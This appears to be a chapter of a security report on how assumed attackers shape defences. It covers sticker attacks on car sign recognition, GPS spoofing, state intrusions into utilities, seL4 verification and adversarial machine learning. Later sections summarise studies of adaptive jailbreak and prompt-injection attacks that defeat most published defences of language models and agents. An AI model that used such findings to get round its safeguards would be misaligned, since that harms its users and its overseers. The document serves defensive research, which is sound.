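Most computed attacks had succeeded against academic models, which anyone can download and study. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried them on real cars. They borrowed or rented four car models from popular brands, all from 2023 or 2024, and drove them at 5 miles an hour towards altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. Two of the cars recognised stop signs, and three recognised 25-mile-an-hour speed limit signs.

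The team had no access to the cars' software. It reproduced three published attacks and computed each pattern on two academic models, hoping that a pattern that fooled the models would also fool the cars. The team tested each of the 30 resulting combinations of attack, model, car and sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which read the altered speed-limit signs correctly every time.

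Wang and colleagues found part of the explanation in how the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are n such moments, and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of hiding the sign is

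pⁿ.

An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, which has the probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attacker has a 50% chance of fooling the car at each of ten moments, they hide a real sign about 0.1% of the time and create a false one 99.9% of the time. Even a 90% chance at each moment hides the sign in only 35% of approaches. These figures exaggerate the difference because the outcomes aren't independent: a pattern that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19. But Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some published attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less once they accounted for the car's memory of signs it had already detected, even when the attacker knew everything about the model.

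Memory can't be the whole explanation, because all the attacks also failed on the one car that didn't keep the stop sign in memory. Three runs per combination are too few to measure reliability. An attack that works 80% of the time will succeed in all three runs about half the time, and one that works 20% of the time will fail in all three just as often. The 6.67% therefore reflects how few combinations worked, not the chance that a particular sticker will fool a particular car.

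The tests also covered displays for human drivers, so they didn't show whether a driverless taxi, which may have a map and other sensors, would run the stop sign. They didn't include night driving, when a projector works best. The results still support much of Gilmer and colleagues' case. An attacker who used one of the two successful patterns against the right car could reliably hide a stop sign. But most people who copied a published attack would fail, while a bag over the sign would have worked on all the cars that read stop signs.

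### Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is also open to both crude and engineered attacks. A receiver works out its position from the timing of satellite signals, which are extremely weak after travelling about 20,000 kilometres. The crude attack is jamming, which blocks the signals with noise so that the receiver loses its position. The engineered attack is spoofing, which imitates the signals so that the receiver calculates a false position.

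In 2012, agents of the US Federal Communications Commission traced interference with a new landing aid at Newark airport to a man in a pickup truck. He had bought a small GPS jammer to stop his employer from tracking the vehicle and was not trying to affect aircraft. The Commission proposed a fine of nearly $32,000 the following year. Jammers like this often cost less than $100. With a clear line of sight, a jamming signal of a tenth of a watt sent from one kilometre away is more than 100,000 times as strong at the receiver as the satellite signal.

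States jam whole regions. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer needs 10,000 times the power to have the same effect 100 times as far away. The tenth-of-a-watt jammer would need one kilowatt at 100 kilometres, which any army can afford. Aircraft are especially exposed because at cruising height they have a line of sight to transmitters hundreds of kilometres away.

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported that losses of satellite signal on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Spoofing grew even faster, from about 300 affected flights a day at the beginning of 2024 to 1,500 a day by August, according to estimates by OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff. Many of these flights were near war zones, where armed forces use false signals to confuse drones and missiles. Like the driver in Newark, these forces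 often disrupt aircraft that they aren't trying to attack.

The two methods require different defences. A pilot usually notices jamming because the position disappears, and can then navigate by motion sensors and radio beacons on the ground. A false position may look normal for a while, so the aircraft has to compare it with another source to detect the error. A driverless taxi can do this more easily than an airliner over the sea, because it can match the buildings around it with a map using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the taxi can drive safely without satellite navigation, both the $100 jammer and the army have much less effect on it.

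### When an engineered attack is worth its cost

Someone who only wants to stop a driverless taxi can use a traffic cone and doesn't need to engineer an attack. Engineering makes more sense when the attack has to stay hidden. Suppose that five driverless taxis pass a junction every hour. If someone covers the stop sign with a bag and it is removed after an hour, it affects five taxis. If stickers stay on the sign for 30 days, 3,600 taxis pass them, and 36 are affected even if the stickers fool only one in a hundred. However, each failure leaves a recording and a location, so the attack will last that long only if the operator doesn't check why its cars are running stop signs.

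A large fleet also makes it more worthwhile to design stickers that cause a car to misread a sign, because a pattern that fools one of the operator's cars will probably fool the others. But somebody still has to put the stickers on each sign, just as they would to cover it with a bag, whereas an attacker who takes over the fleet's software through a supplier doesn't have to visit any signs.

A projector is most useful for attacking one particular vehicle. A bag over the sign would endanger everyone at the junction and alert the police before the target arrived. An attacker who wants to harm one passenger and make it look like an accident could wait nearby and use a projector to hide the sign for a few seconds. But this attacker has to succeed at the first attempt, and hiding the sign in 99% of frames may not be enough. If the car could detect and remember the sign from any one of 100 independent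 frames, the attack would work only 37% of the time. Passing traffic might also stop for the sign, in which case there would be no collision.

Few vandals would spend months preparing an attack with such odds. An intelligence service might, if it had a stolen copy of the model to practise on. The operator therefore has a reason to protect the model's weights from states, even if pranksters cause nearly all its daily trouble.

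## State attacks on critical systems and the software built to resist them

Several states have broken into the computers that run factories, power plants and waterworks, though none has been publicly caught attacking a driverless taxi. Investigators have described three of these operations in enough detail to trace them from the initial break-in to its effects: the Stuxnet malware in Iran, the sabotage of Polish energy companies in December 2025, and a Chinese group's prolonged intrusion into American utilities.

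### Breaking centrifuges in Iran

The Stuxnet malware targeted Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium by spinning gas in thousands of fast, fragile centrifuges. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted making it, although American officials described the operation to a New York Times reporter. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the code and from pictures of the plant's control rooms.

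The controllers, the small industrial computers that operate the valves and motors, probably had no internet connection. Langner concludes that the attackers infected outside contractors, who then carried Stuxnet on laptops and USB sticks past the guards. The antivirus company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. According to SecurityWeek, a Dutch newspaper later reported that an agent had planted a version of Stuxnet at the site, apparently in a water pump. Langner objected that a water pump can't carry Stuxnet.

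The first version took over the controllers that protect the centrifuges from excess pressure. According to Langner, it worked in four steps:

1. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens showed a healthy plant.
2. It closed valves at both ends of each group of centrifuges. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out.
3. It altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, which kept the relief valves shut as the pressure rose.
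4. It stopped before the centrifuges broke in large numbers, because hundreds of sudden failures would have given the sabotage away.

A second version, from 2009, was cruder. About once a month it either sped the centrifuges up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes, or slowed them almost to a halt and then sped them up again. It exploited four unpatched Windows flaws and used certificates stolen from two companies to pass as legitimate software. These methods made it more conspicuous, and a little-known Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. Someone had uploaded the first version to a public malware scanner in 2007, but nobody recognised it.

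How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010), a research group in Washington, wrote that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number unnoticed. The institute said Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, though these machines often broke on their own. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back two years, and doubts that destroying every centrifuge at once would have delayed it longer. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock.

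A casual attacker could not have tested Stuxnet. Langner argues that the developers must have had a working copy of part of the Natanz plant, running on real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave differently. Estimates of the total effort vary widely. Symantec thought that five to ten core developers might have needed six months, not counting managers and testers. SecurityWeek reports an estimate of $1–2 billion, reportedly from Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, which two other security researchers doubted. The programming alone would fit RAND's OC3, the grade for a criminal gang, but the spying, the test plant and the route into Natanz make Stuxnet a state operation.

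### Stopping a turbine in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and two plants that produce heat and electricity. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, described most of these attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

Each farm had a firewall that engineers also used for remote access. Its login page was open to the internet and required only a password. The attackers wiped these devices, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got in. Some of the firewalls had gone unpatched for long periods, and companies in the industry often use the same password at several sites. Behind the firewalls, many controllers still had their factory passwords. The attackers logged in and installed damaged software that made the controllers restart endlessly. The grid companies lost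 contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity.

The larger of the two plants supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders were in its network by spring 2025, looking for industrial control systems, and in July they copied the company's database of users' scrambled passwords. On 29 December, attackers used the company's own system for distributing settings to send out a wiper, a program that destroys files. CERT Polska could not prove that they were the same people. The antivirus software missed the wiper, but a separate monitoring program had placed decoy files on the computers and blocked the wiper when the decoys began to change. By then it had started running on more than 100 machines. A modified version sent later that day also failed.

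The attackers got further at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, which took more than three months of work, traces their route:

1. They entered a wind farm through its firewall and found a mobile router there.
2. The router gave them access to a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its equipment.
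3. On that network they found a controller belonging to the heating plant, which still had its factory password.
4. Through this controller they explored the plant's own network for a week, including on Christmas Day.
5. On 29 December they switched three of the plant's controllers to "stop" and locked them with a new password.

A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or power. Maintenance was under way that day, so the plant at first blamed a mistake by the contractor's engineers. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack through a private mobile network, but it found that the configuration that made this one possible was common in Poland.

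In July 2026 the British government and EU member states blamed the attack on Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. CERT Polska's public evidence is narrower, showing that the hijacked servers and routers largely matched those of a known hacking group interested in energy companies. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas Ormiston (2026), in *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'*, refers to heating. CERT Polska's findings fit heating much better, because the grid would have remained stable even if it had lost all 30 farms. The threat to heating is also hard to judge, because the wiper destroyed data and might not have stopped the boilers.

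The attackers tried factory passwords, as a vandal could have, but they also knew how to disable equipment from several manufacturers, had months to prepare, and could strike more than thirty sites on the same day. They demanded no ransom, so a defender who expected only profitable attacks would not have predicted this one.

### Five years inside American utilities

Volt Typhoon is Western agencies' name for a group of hackers working for the Chinese state. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which the American cyber defence agency CISA issued with the NSA and the FBI, describes the group's break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

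Volt Typhoon first studies an organisation's network, its security measures and its key technical staff. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd. It usually enters through a flaw in a router, firewall or remote-access device, obtains an administrator's password, and copies the database of all users' passwords to crack elsewhere. After that it does very little, and it rarely installs malware, instead using the administration tools already on the computers. At one organisation it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords up to date.

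The agencies have reported no sabotage, but they believe with high confidence that the group is preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. They infer this from its choice of targets and from its behaviour, which doesn't look like ordinary spying. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. China denies any involvement.

Volt Typhoon's campaign has continued since it was exposed. Dragos (2026), an industrial security company, linked Volt Typhoon to a second group. According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, this group breaks into utilities and then hands the access to Volt Typhoon. Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said that some compromised sites will never be found, and that many water companies will never have the skill to look. Dragos has a commercial interest in the problem because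 it sells that skill, but American officials also think their own count of victims is too low.

| | Stuxnet | Poland | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | Contractors' laptops and USB sticks | Remote access without a second login check | Flaws in routers, firewalls and remote-access devices |
| **Time before discovery** | About three years from the first known sample | Up to nine months at the larger plant, eleven days at the smaller | At least five years at some victims |
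| **Effect** | Perhaps 1,000 broken centrifuges | Lost contact with about 30 farms, one turbine stopped briefly | No known disruption |
| **What a casual attacker lacks** | A test plant and detailed knowledge of the target | Months of preparation and knowledge of many kinds of equipment | Willingness to wait years without any return |

### Guessed passwords and old flaws

Even Stuxnet, the usual example of the secret, expensive tools that people often associate with state attacks, used a Windows flaw that had already been made public. A security magazine had published details of that flaw, one of four in Windows that the malware used, in April 2009, more than a year before Microsoft fixed it. Langner found no unknown flaws in the controllers. The malware used features that the manufacturer had provided for engineers, much as the attackers in Poland used the ordinary command that stops a controller.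 Such features may stay for decades because customers depend on them, whereas a manufacturer can repair a flaw in weeks.

In November 2023, hackers from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, began breaking into Microsoft's e-mail by trying a few common passwords on many accounts, slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. One password opened an old test account that had no second login check. Through that account they took control of a forgotten test application with privileges in the company's real systems, and used it to give themselves access to employees' mailboxes. They read the e-mail of senior executives and of security and legal staff until Microsoft noticed in January 2024. Also in November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over controllers at American water utilities. Some of the controllers still had the factory password "1111".

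Volt Typhoon can find new flaws, but it often uses published ones. In one case it probably entered through a known flaw in an unpatched firewall. It has also tried default passwords on industrial systems.

These cases show that a state will use an easy way in if it finds one, so basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, installing updates and requiring a second login check, are necessary even against the most capable attackers. The cases don't show what share of state attacks are simple, because investigators are more likely to catch the simple ones.

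The Polish attacks were close to an experiment on the effect of default passwords. At some farms, the computer staff used to monitor the equipment had the default administrator password, and the attackers got in and ran the wiper. At farms where the password was different, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged.

The same attacks show why hygiene is not enough. The company that installed the wind farm's mobile router had replaced the factory password, but the attackers still got in, and CERT Polska could not discover how. At the heating plant, the attackers twice failed to log in to the firewall, but they had already entered by another route. Many of the farms' controllers could have checked that new software came from the manufacturer. Nobody had switched this check on, and even if someone had, an attacker could have used a known flaw to bypass it.

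Good security hygiene makes an attack harder, but a state may still make the effort when the target is a power grid. The operator therefore also has to limit what an intruder can do, as the larger plant did with its decoy files, and be able to recover, as the smaller plant could with its backups.

### What the supplier can reach

A supplier may have access that no outsider could get by guessing passwords. Project GUNMAN was the American operation that found Soviet bugs in typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. In 1984 the NSA replaced about eleven tons of the embassy's equipment and shipped the old machines home, where its engineers X-rayed them. One engineer noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch, and further X-rays revealed the bug. Ordinary inspections had missed the bugs for years, partly because the Soviets could turn them off when they expected inspectors. Checking the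 maker's name would not have helped, because the embassy had bought genuine typewriters from a trusted American company.

The Defense Science Board warned in 2013 that the Pentagon took great care over its weapons' hardware but much less over the computer networks supporting them, which contained more and more foreign parts. Suppliers can gain access to modern vehicles even more easily. A manufacturer that updates its vehicles over the mobile network doesn't have to hide a bug in them, because the owner has agreed to the connection.

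Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses in 2025 in a disused mine, where outside signals could not interfere. The new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong could receive software over the air, unlike the three-year-old Dutch bus, and its mobile connection also gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or put it out of action. Nobody could steer it remotely, and its cameras had no internet connection.

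The test showed what the manufacturer could do, but not that it had ever misused the connection or planned to. Many Western vehicles also accept remote updates, and a state could get in by hacking their makers. The main difference is that the Chinese government has more power over a Chinese company. Ruter responded by setting stricter requirements for new buses and planning to add firewalls and delay incoming updates so its staff could inspect them. These measures are useful whoever controls the connection. Removing the SIM card would be simpler, but the bus would then miss updates that fix its flaws.

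The United States excludes suppliers by country. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans the sale of connected cars whose communication or automated-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, so a city bus like the one in Oslo would be exempt.

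Banning products by country of origin is easy to apply and removes the most direct form of access, in which a government orders a company to misuse its own product, but it doesn't stop a state from breaking into products made elsewhere. Volt Typhoon, for example, hid its traffic behind hijacked routers from Cisco and NETGEAR, both American brands. The driverless-taxi company would still have to ask what an update could do to a car if an attacker had taken over the supplier.

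### A suspected backdoor in American cryptography

People can also suspect a state of more than the evidence shows. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects a large share of internet traffic, depends on a curve whose details are public. The NSA supplied the curves for an American standard adopted in 2000. It had generated them from long "seed" numbers whose origin it never explained. Some cryptographers wondered whether the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

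The idea was reasonable, since the NSA had promoted another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, that could have a backdoor. Whoever chose its constants could predict its output. Researchers pointed this out in 2007, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology withdrew the generator after documents from Edward Snowden increased the suspicion. Researchers could explain exactly how that backdoor would work, but nobody ever found a weakness in the curves.

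In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its AI models had worked out the source of the seeds in less than half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. People had been searching for a joke phrase because an NSA employee remembered one. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

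This finding makes a backdoor much less plausible because it leaves far fewer seeds to choose from. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, a number with 49 digits. If the clock counted in seconds, a year would provide only about 31.5 million of them. An agency limited to these would need a secret weakness that occurred about once in every few million curves, and other mathematicians would have had a good chance of discovering one that common. The finding doesn't rule out a backdoor, since someone could have run the generator many times.

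A state's ability to attack is reason enough for a defender to take cheap precautions, such as switching to a different elliptic curve in a new product or putting a firewall in a bus. Scrapping a fleet of buses is expensive enough to require some evidence that the state intends to use its access.

### Proving that the software has no such flaw

None of these defences removes flaws in the software itself, which a patient attacker may find. From 2012 to 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS, to see whether engineers could build vehicle software without such flaws. They used formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof covers every input the specification allows, not just those tried in testing.

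The two best-known test vehicles were a small quadcopter drone and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start of the programme, a red team of experts paid by DARPA to attack the vehicles easily took over the drone from a laptop.

The engineers rebuilt the drone's flight software in a programming language that rules out memory errors. In a typical memory error, a message that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to plant commands. The engineers also analysed the whole design to show that a command from the ground could reach the flight controls only after the drone had checked who sent it. They proved these particular properties, but nobody proved that the drone was secure in every respect.

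The helicopter had far too much existing software to rewrite, so the engineers used the seL4 kernel to divide it into compartments. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can reach. A team in Australia had published the main proof in 2009, which showed that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of code match their specification. Later proofs showed that seL4 enforces the boundaries between programs.

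Each program on seL4 holds a set of permissions that it cannot forge, each allowing a specific action on a specific object, such as reading one area of memory. If an attacker takes over the camera software and tries to alter the flight controls, the software can only make requests to the kernel or use memory that the kernel has assigned to it. It has no permission for the flight controls' memory, so the processor blocks the attempt. The attacker can ruin the pictures but gains no more power over the flight than the camera software already had. An ordinary operating system also separates programs, but its kernel has millions of lines of code, and a single flaw in them can expose every program.

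The red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt drone, with full access to its source code, and could not take it over. When the team attacked the helicopter in 2015, DARPA let them start with control of the compartment that ran the camera. They could crash that compartment but could not break out of it or disturb the flight. In 2017 the helicopter flew over Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer, and the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

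Six weeks is a short time compared with the years available to the makers of Stuxnet, and a failed attack is weak evidence by itself. The proofs make it much stronger, because they cover attacks that the red team didn't think of. However, they hold only under certain assumptions and leave several things out:

- **Hardware.** The proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes. A state that altered the chip, as the Soviets altered the typewriters, could get around them.
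- **Timing.** Programs that share a processor can slow each other down, and one may be able to infer another's secrets from the delays. The original proofs don't cover this.
- **Permissions.** If an engineer gives the camera software access to the flight controls by mistake, the kernel will faithfully allow it.
- **Valid commands and false data.** The software obeys anyone who has the right key, and it may follow a false satellite signal.

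The last of these matters most for the operations in Iran, Poland and the United States. Volt Typhoon logs in with valid passwords. In Poland the controllers accepted a stop command from someone who had reached them over the plant's network, and a perfectly verified controller with the same settings would have stopped too. Verification therefore doesn't replace basic measures such as good passwords and updates. It deals with the flaws that remain once those measures are in place, which are the ones a state is most likely to pay for.

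The work involved is another reason to verify only a small core. The original seL4 project took about 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 100 million lines of code in a modern car would take around 230,000 person-years. The taxi company could instead verify only the kernel and the emergency braking software, and put the mobile connection, the passenger screen and the perception model in separate compartments. Someone who took over the passenger screen could then not interfere with the brakes. The perception model is harder to secure because the car has to act on its output. The kernel can stop it from rewriting other software, but nobody can prove that it recognizes every stop sign, because nobody has specified exactly which images contain one.

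## How the assumed attacker shapes the defence of machine-learning models

Most research on defending models against adversarial examples assumes a limit on how an attacker can change an input, such as an image. The developer trains the model to give the right answer after any change within that limit, so the defence may not work against real attackers who exceed it.

### The allowed set

During training, a computer adjusts a model's weights, written together as θ, to reduce the loss L, a number that rises as the model's answers get worse. Each training example has an input x, such as an image, and a correct answer y. Ordinary training aims for the lowest average loss over all the examples. The standard formula for withstanding an attacker adds a search for the worst case:

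min over θ of E{ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) }.

Here δ is a change to the input, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the examples. For each example, the computer searches S for the change that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example. It repeats both steps many times. In nearly all the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed in 2018, S contained every change up to a certain size, such as every change that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount.

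The set S is the threat model in mathematical form. It describes what the attacker can do, and the training gives no assurance against attacks outside it.

Suppose a simple medical model looks for a disease in scans using one of two measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports the disease when the measurement is above 0.5. Brightness is 0.8 in sick patients and 0.2 in healthy ones, except that 5% of scans show the opposite. Texture is 0.52 in sick patients and 0.48 in healthy ones, and only 1% of scans show the opposite. Ordinary training would select texture because it is right more often. But if an attacker can move each measurement by up to 0.1, they can push every texture reading across the 0.5 threshold, so worst-case training would select brightness.

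| Largest change the attacker makes | Accuracy using texture | Accuracy using brightness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1 (inside the set) | 0% | 95% |
| 0.4 (outside the set) | 0% | 0% |

The brightness rule withstands every change in the set but fails completely against a larger one. Real models usually fail more gradually. If nobody ever tampers with the scans, the protection gives the hospital four more wrong diagnoses in every hundred and no benefit.

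A larger set doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, but so many pixel values change that the shifted picture falls outside the usual sets. A set big enough to include it would also include pictures that look obviously different from the original.

Few real attackers have to keep their changes small. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. A spammer's message has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run, but neither needs to resemble an earlier message or program. A person banned from a building needs a disguise that fools the face-recognition camera without making the guards suspicious. A thief who holds a fake face up to a stolen phone doesn't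 have to preserve anything. Training a model against tiny pixel changes does little to stop any of these people.

### What the attacker knows

The most damaging change to an input is easiest to find for an attacker who has the model's weights, because they can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. Researchers call this a white-box attack. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, assume that a white-box attacker also knows how the developer trained the model and on what kind of data.

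A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's inner workings but may still have useful access. Chakraborty and colleagues describe one attacker who can send the model inputs and study its outputs, and another who can only watch other people's inputs and outputs. A third has only data similar to the training data, but can use it to train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the original, much as Wang and colleagues did when they tested stickers on commercial cars.

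Most real attackers probably fall between these extremes, according to *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022). For example, a criminal may know which features of a web page a phishing detector checks, but not how much each one counts.

Researchers often assume attackers have more access than companies give them. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares published attacks with the answers of 271 people who worked on AI in industry in 2023. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the weights and a way to submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% described one open to black-box attacks.

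Respondents usually allowed outsiders either few or no queries, or an unlimited number. About 37% allowed none, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% allowed any number. Eight of the eleven black-box attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but fewer than 5% of respondents reported a limit in that range.

A company can make many attacks on its model impractical by limiting queries, provided it also stops attackers from opening hundreds of accounts. This works only while the weights stay secret, because an attacker with a stolen copy can query it without limit.

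### The case for planning against cheap tricks

Many practitioners think researchers worry about the wrong attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics, so companies haven't prioritised defences against computed attacks. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved an adversarial example.

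Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose detector uses machine learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to check. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. When they looked closely at a few of the others, they found tricks that had been around for decades and still worked.

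This is good evidence that cheap tricks are common, but weaker evidence that computed attacks are rare. The sample contained only pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. A fully successful computed attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so nobody would have sent it to an expert. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

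They also argue that an attacker has to defeat a whole system, of which the model is only one part. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the early ones block anyone who sends large numbers of messages, including someone testing the model by trial and error. Most of the research is about attacks on deep learning, a kind of machine learning that works best in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system's verdict may also come late, so a spammer can't easily tell which message triggered it.

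The number of queries can also be a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who values time more than queries would prefer the third-placed team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 on attacking or defending machine learning. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the cost of human work.

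More recent work on other detectors partly supports them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies software that looks for intruders in network traffic, calls gradient attacks impractical there because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. But an attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that someone could instead try random changes and keep the best ones.

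### The case for strong tests

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers learn how it works. Researchers check for this with an adaptive attack, designed to beat that particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports adaptive attacks on nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of the defences failed. Many of the nine had only made gradients hard to compute, which stopped the standard attack without making the model any more reliable.

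Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker with full knowledge can do everything that one with no knowledge can. If a defence's reported results are better against the attacker with full knowledge, the test probably missed the best attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of test to 12 published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an e-mail, to make it act against its user. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested a fixed list of old attacks or an automated attack that took no account of the defence.

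The team searched for attacks in four ways: using gradients, a language model that learned from its successes, a search that repeatedly altered the most promising attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. It assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power and chose the method most likely to work against each defence.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
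|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for the other two |
| A separate filter that flags suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, and the other failed in every case |

A fixed list of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences that relied on extra instructions. 76% of attacks got past one of the hidden checks even when the attacker knew nothing about it, so keeping it secret would have helped only a little.

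The formula at the start of the section helps explain why training on attacks failed. In worst-case training, the computer searches for a new worst case at every step. These developers had mostly trained on attacks prepared in advance, so their models learned to resist those and little else. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training that includes the search has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kinds of attack it searches for.

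The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best. They also don't show how much computing power an attack needs, because the team deliberately set no tight limit on it. A filter that fails against a well-equipped laboratory might still stop most petty criminals, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for this.

The human contestants' results weaken the argument that real attackers are harmless because they don't compute gradients. A simple program finds attacks on image models far better than a person can, but gradient methods are still unreliable against language models, and people do better by writing ordinary text. On a selection of the tests, the contestants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. None of them needed the model's weights, although hundreds of people working on the same problem are stronger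 than a typical criminal.

Persistence helps attackers even against better models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents (AI systems that can take actions for their users) in 21 scenarios. On the first attempt, 0–1% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker could study each reply and try again for up to 15 rounds, 8.3–19.0% did. Averages can hide a serious weakness in a model. The two best defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had similar overall results, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. The defenders had no memory of earlier rounds, so an operator who blocks a sender after several suspicious messages might do better.

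The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues describe what attackers do while easy methods work, and Nasr and colleagues describe what could happen if attackers made more effort. Both see some value in defences that stop only weak attackers. A company needs the first kind of evidence to decide which attackers to expect, and the second to find out whether its defence would stop them. Testing against fixed attacks is enough only if the likely attackers won't adapt, and those who make money from their attacks usually do adapt.

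More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked standards for "adversary-calibrated" testing as the second most cost-effective of the proposed priorities. In these tests, the people playing the attacker have roughly the abilities of the expected adversary. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells this kind of testing.

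### A spam filter, a medical model and an agent

A spam filter faces attackers every minute, and most of them try to make small profits from large numbers of messages. Its developers can see which spam gets through and retrain the filter on it. Gilmer and colleagues note that defenders have a big advantage when they can respond after an attack. Recent spam is therefore a reasonable test of the filter, as long as the developers keep updating the test. Training against worst-case attacks would make sense only if it blocked very few additional legitimate messages, since missing a job offer is worse than receiving another advertisement.

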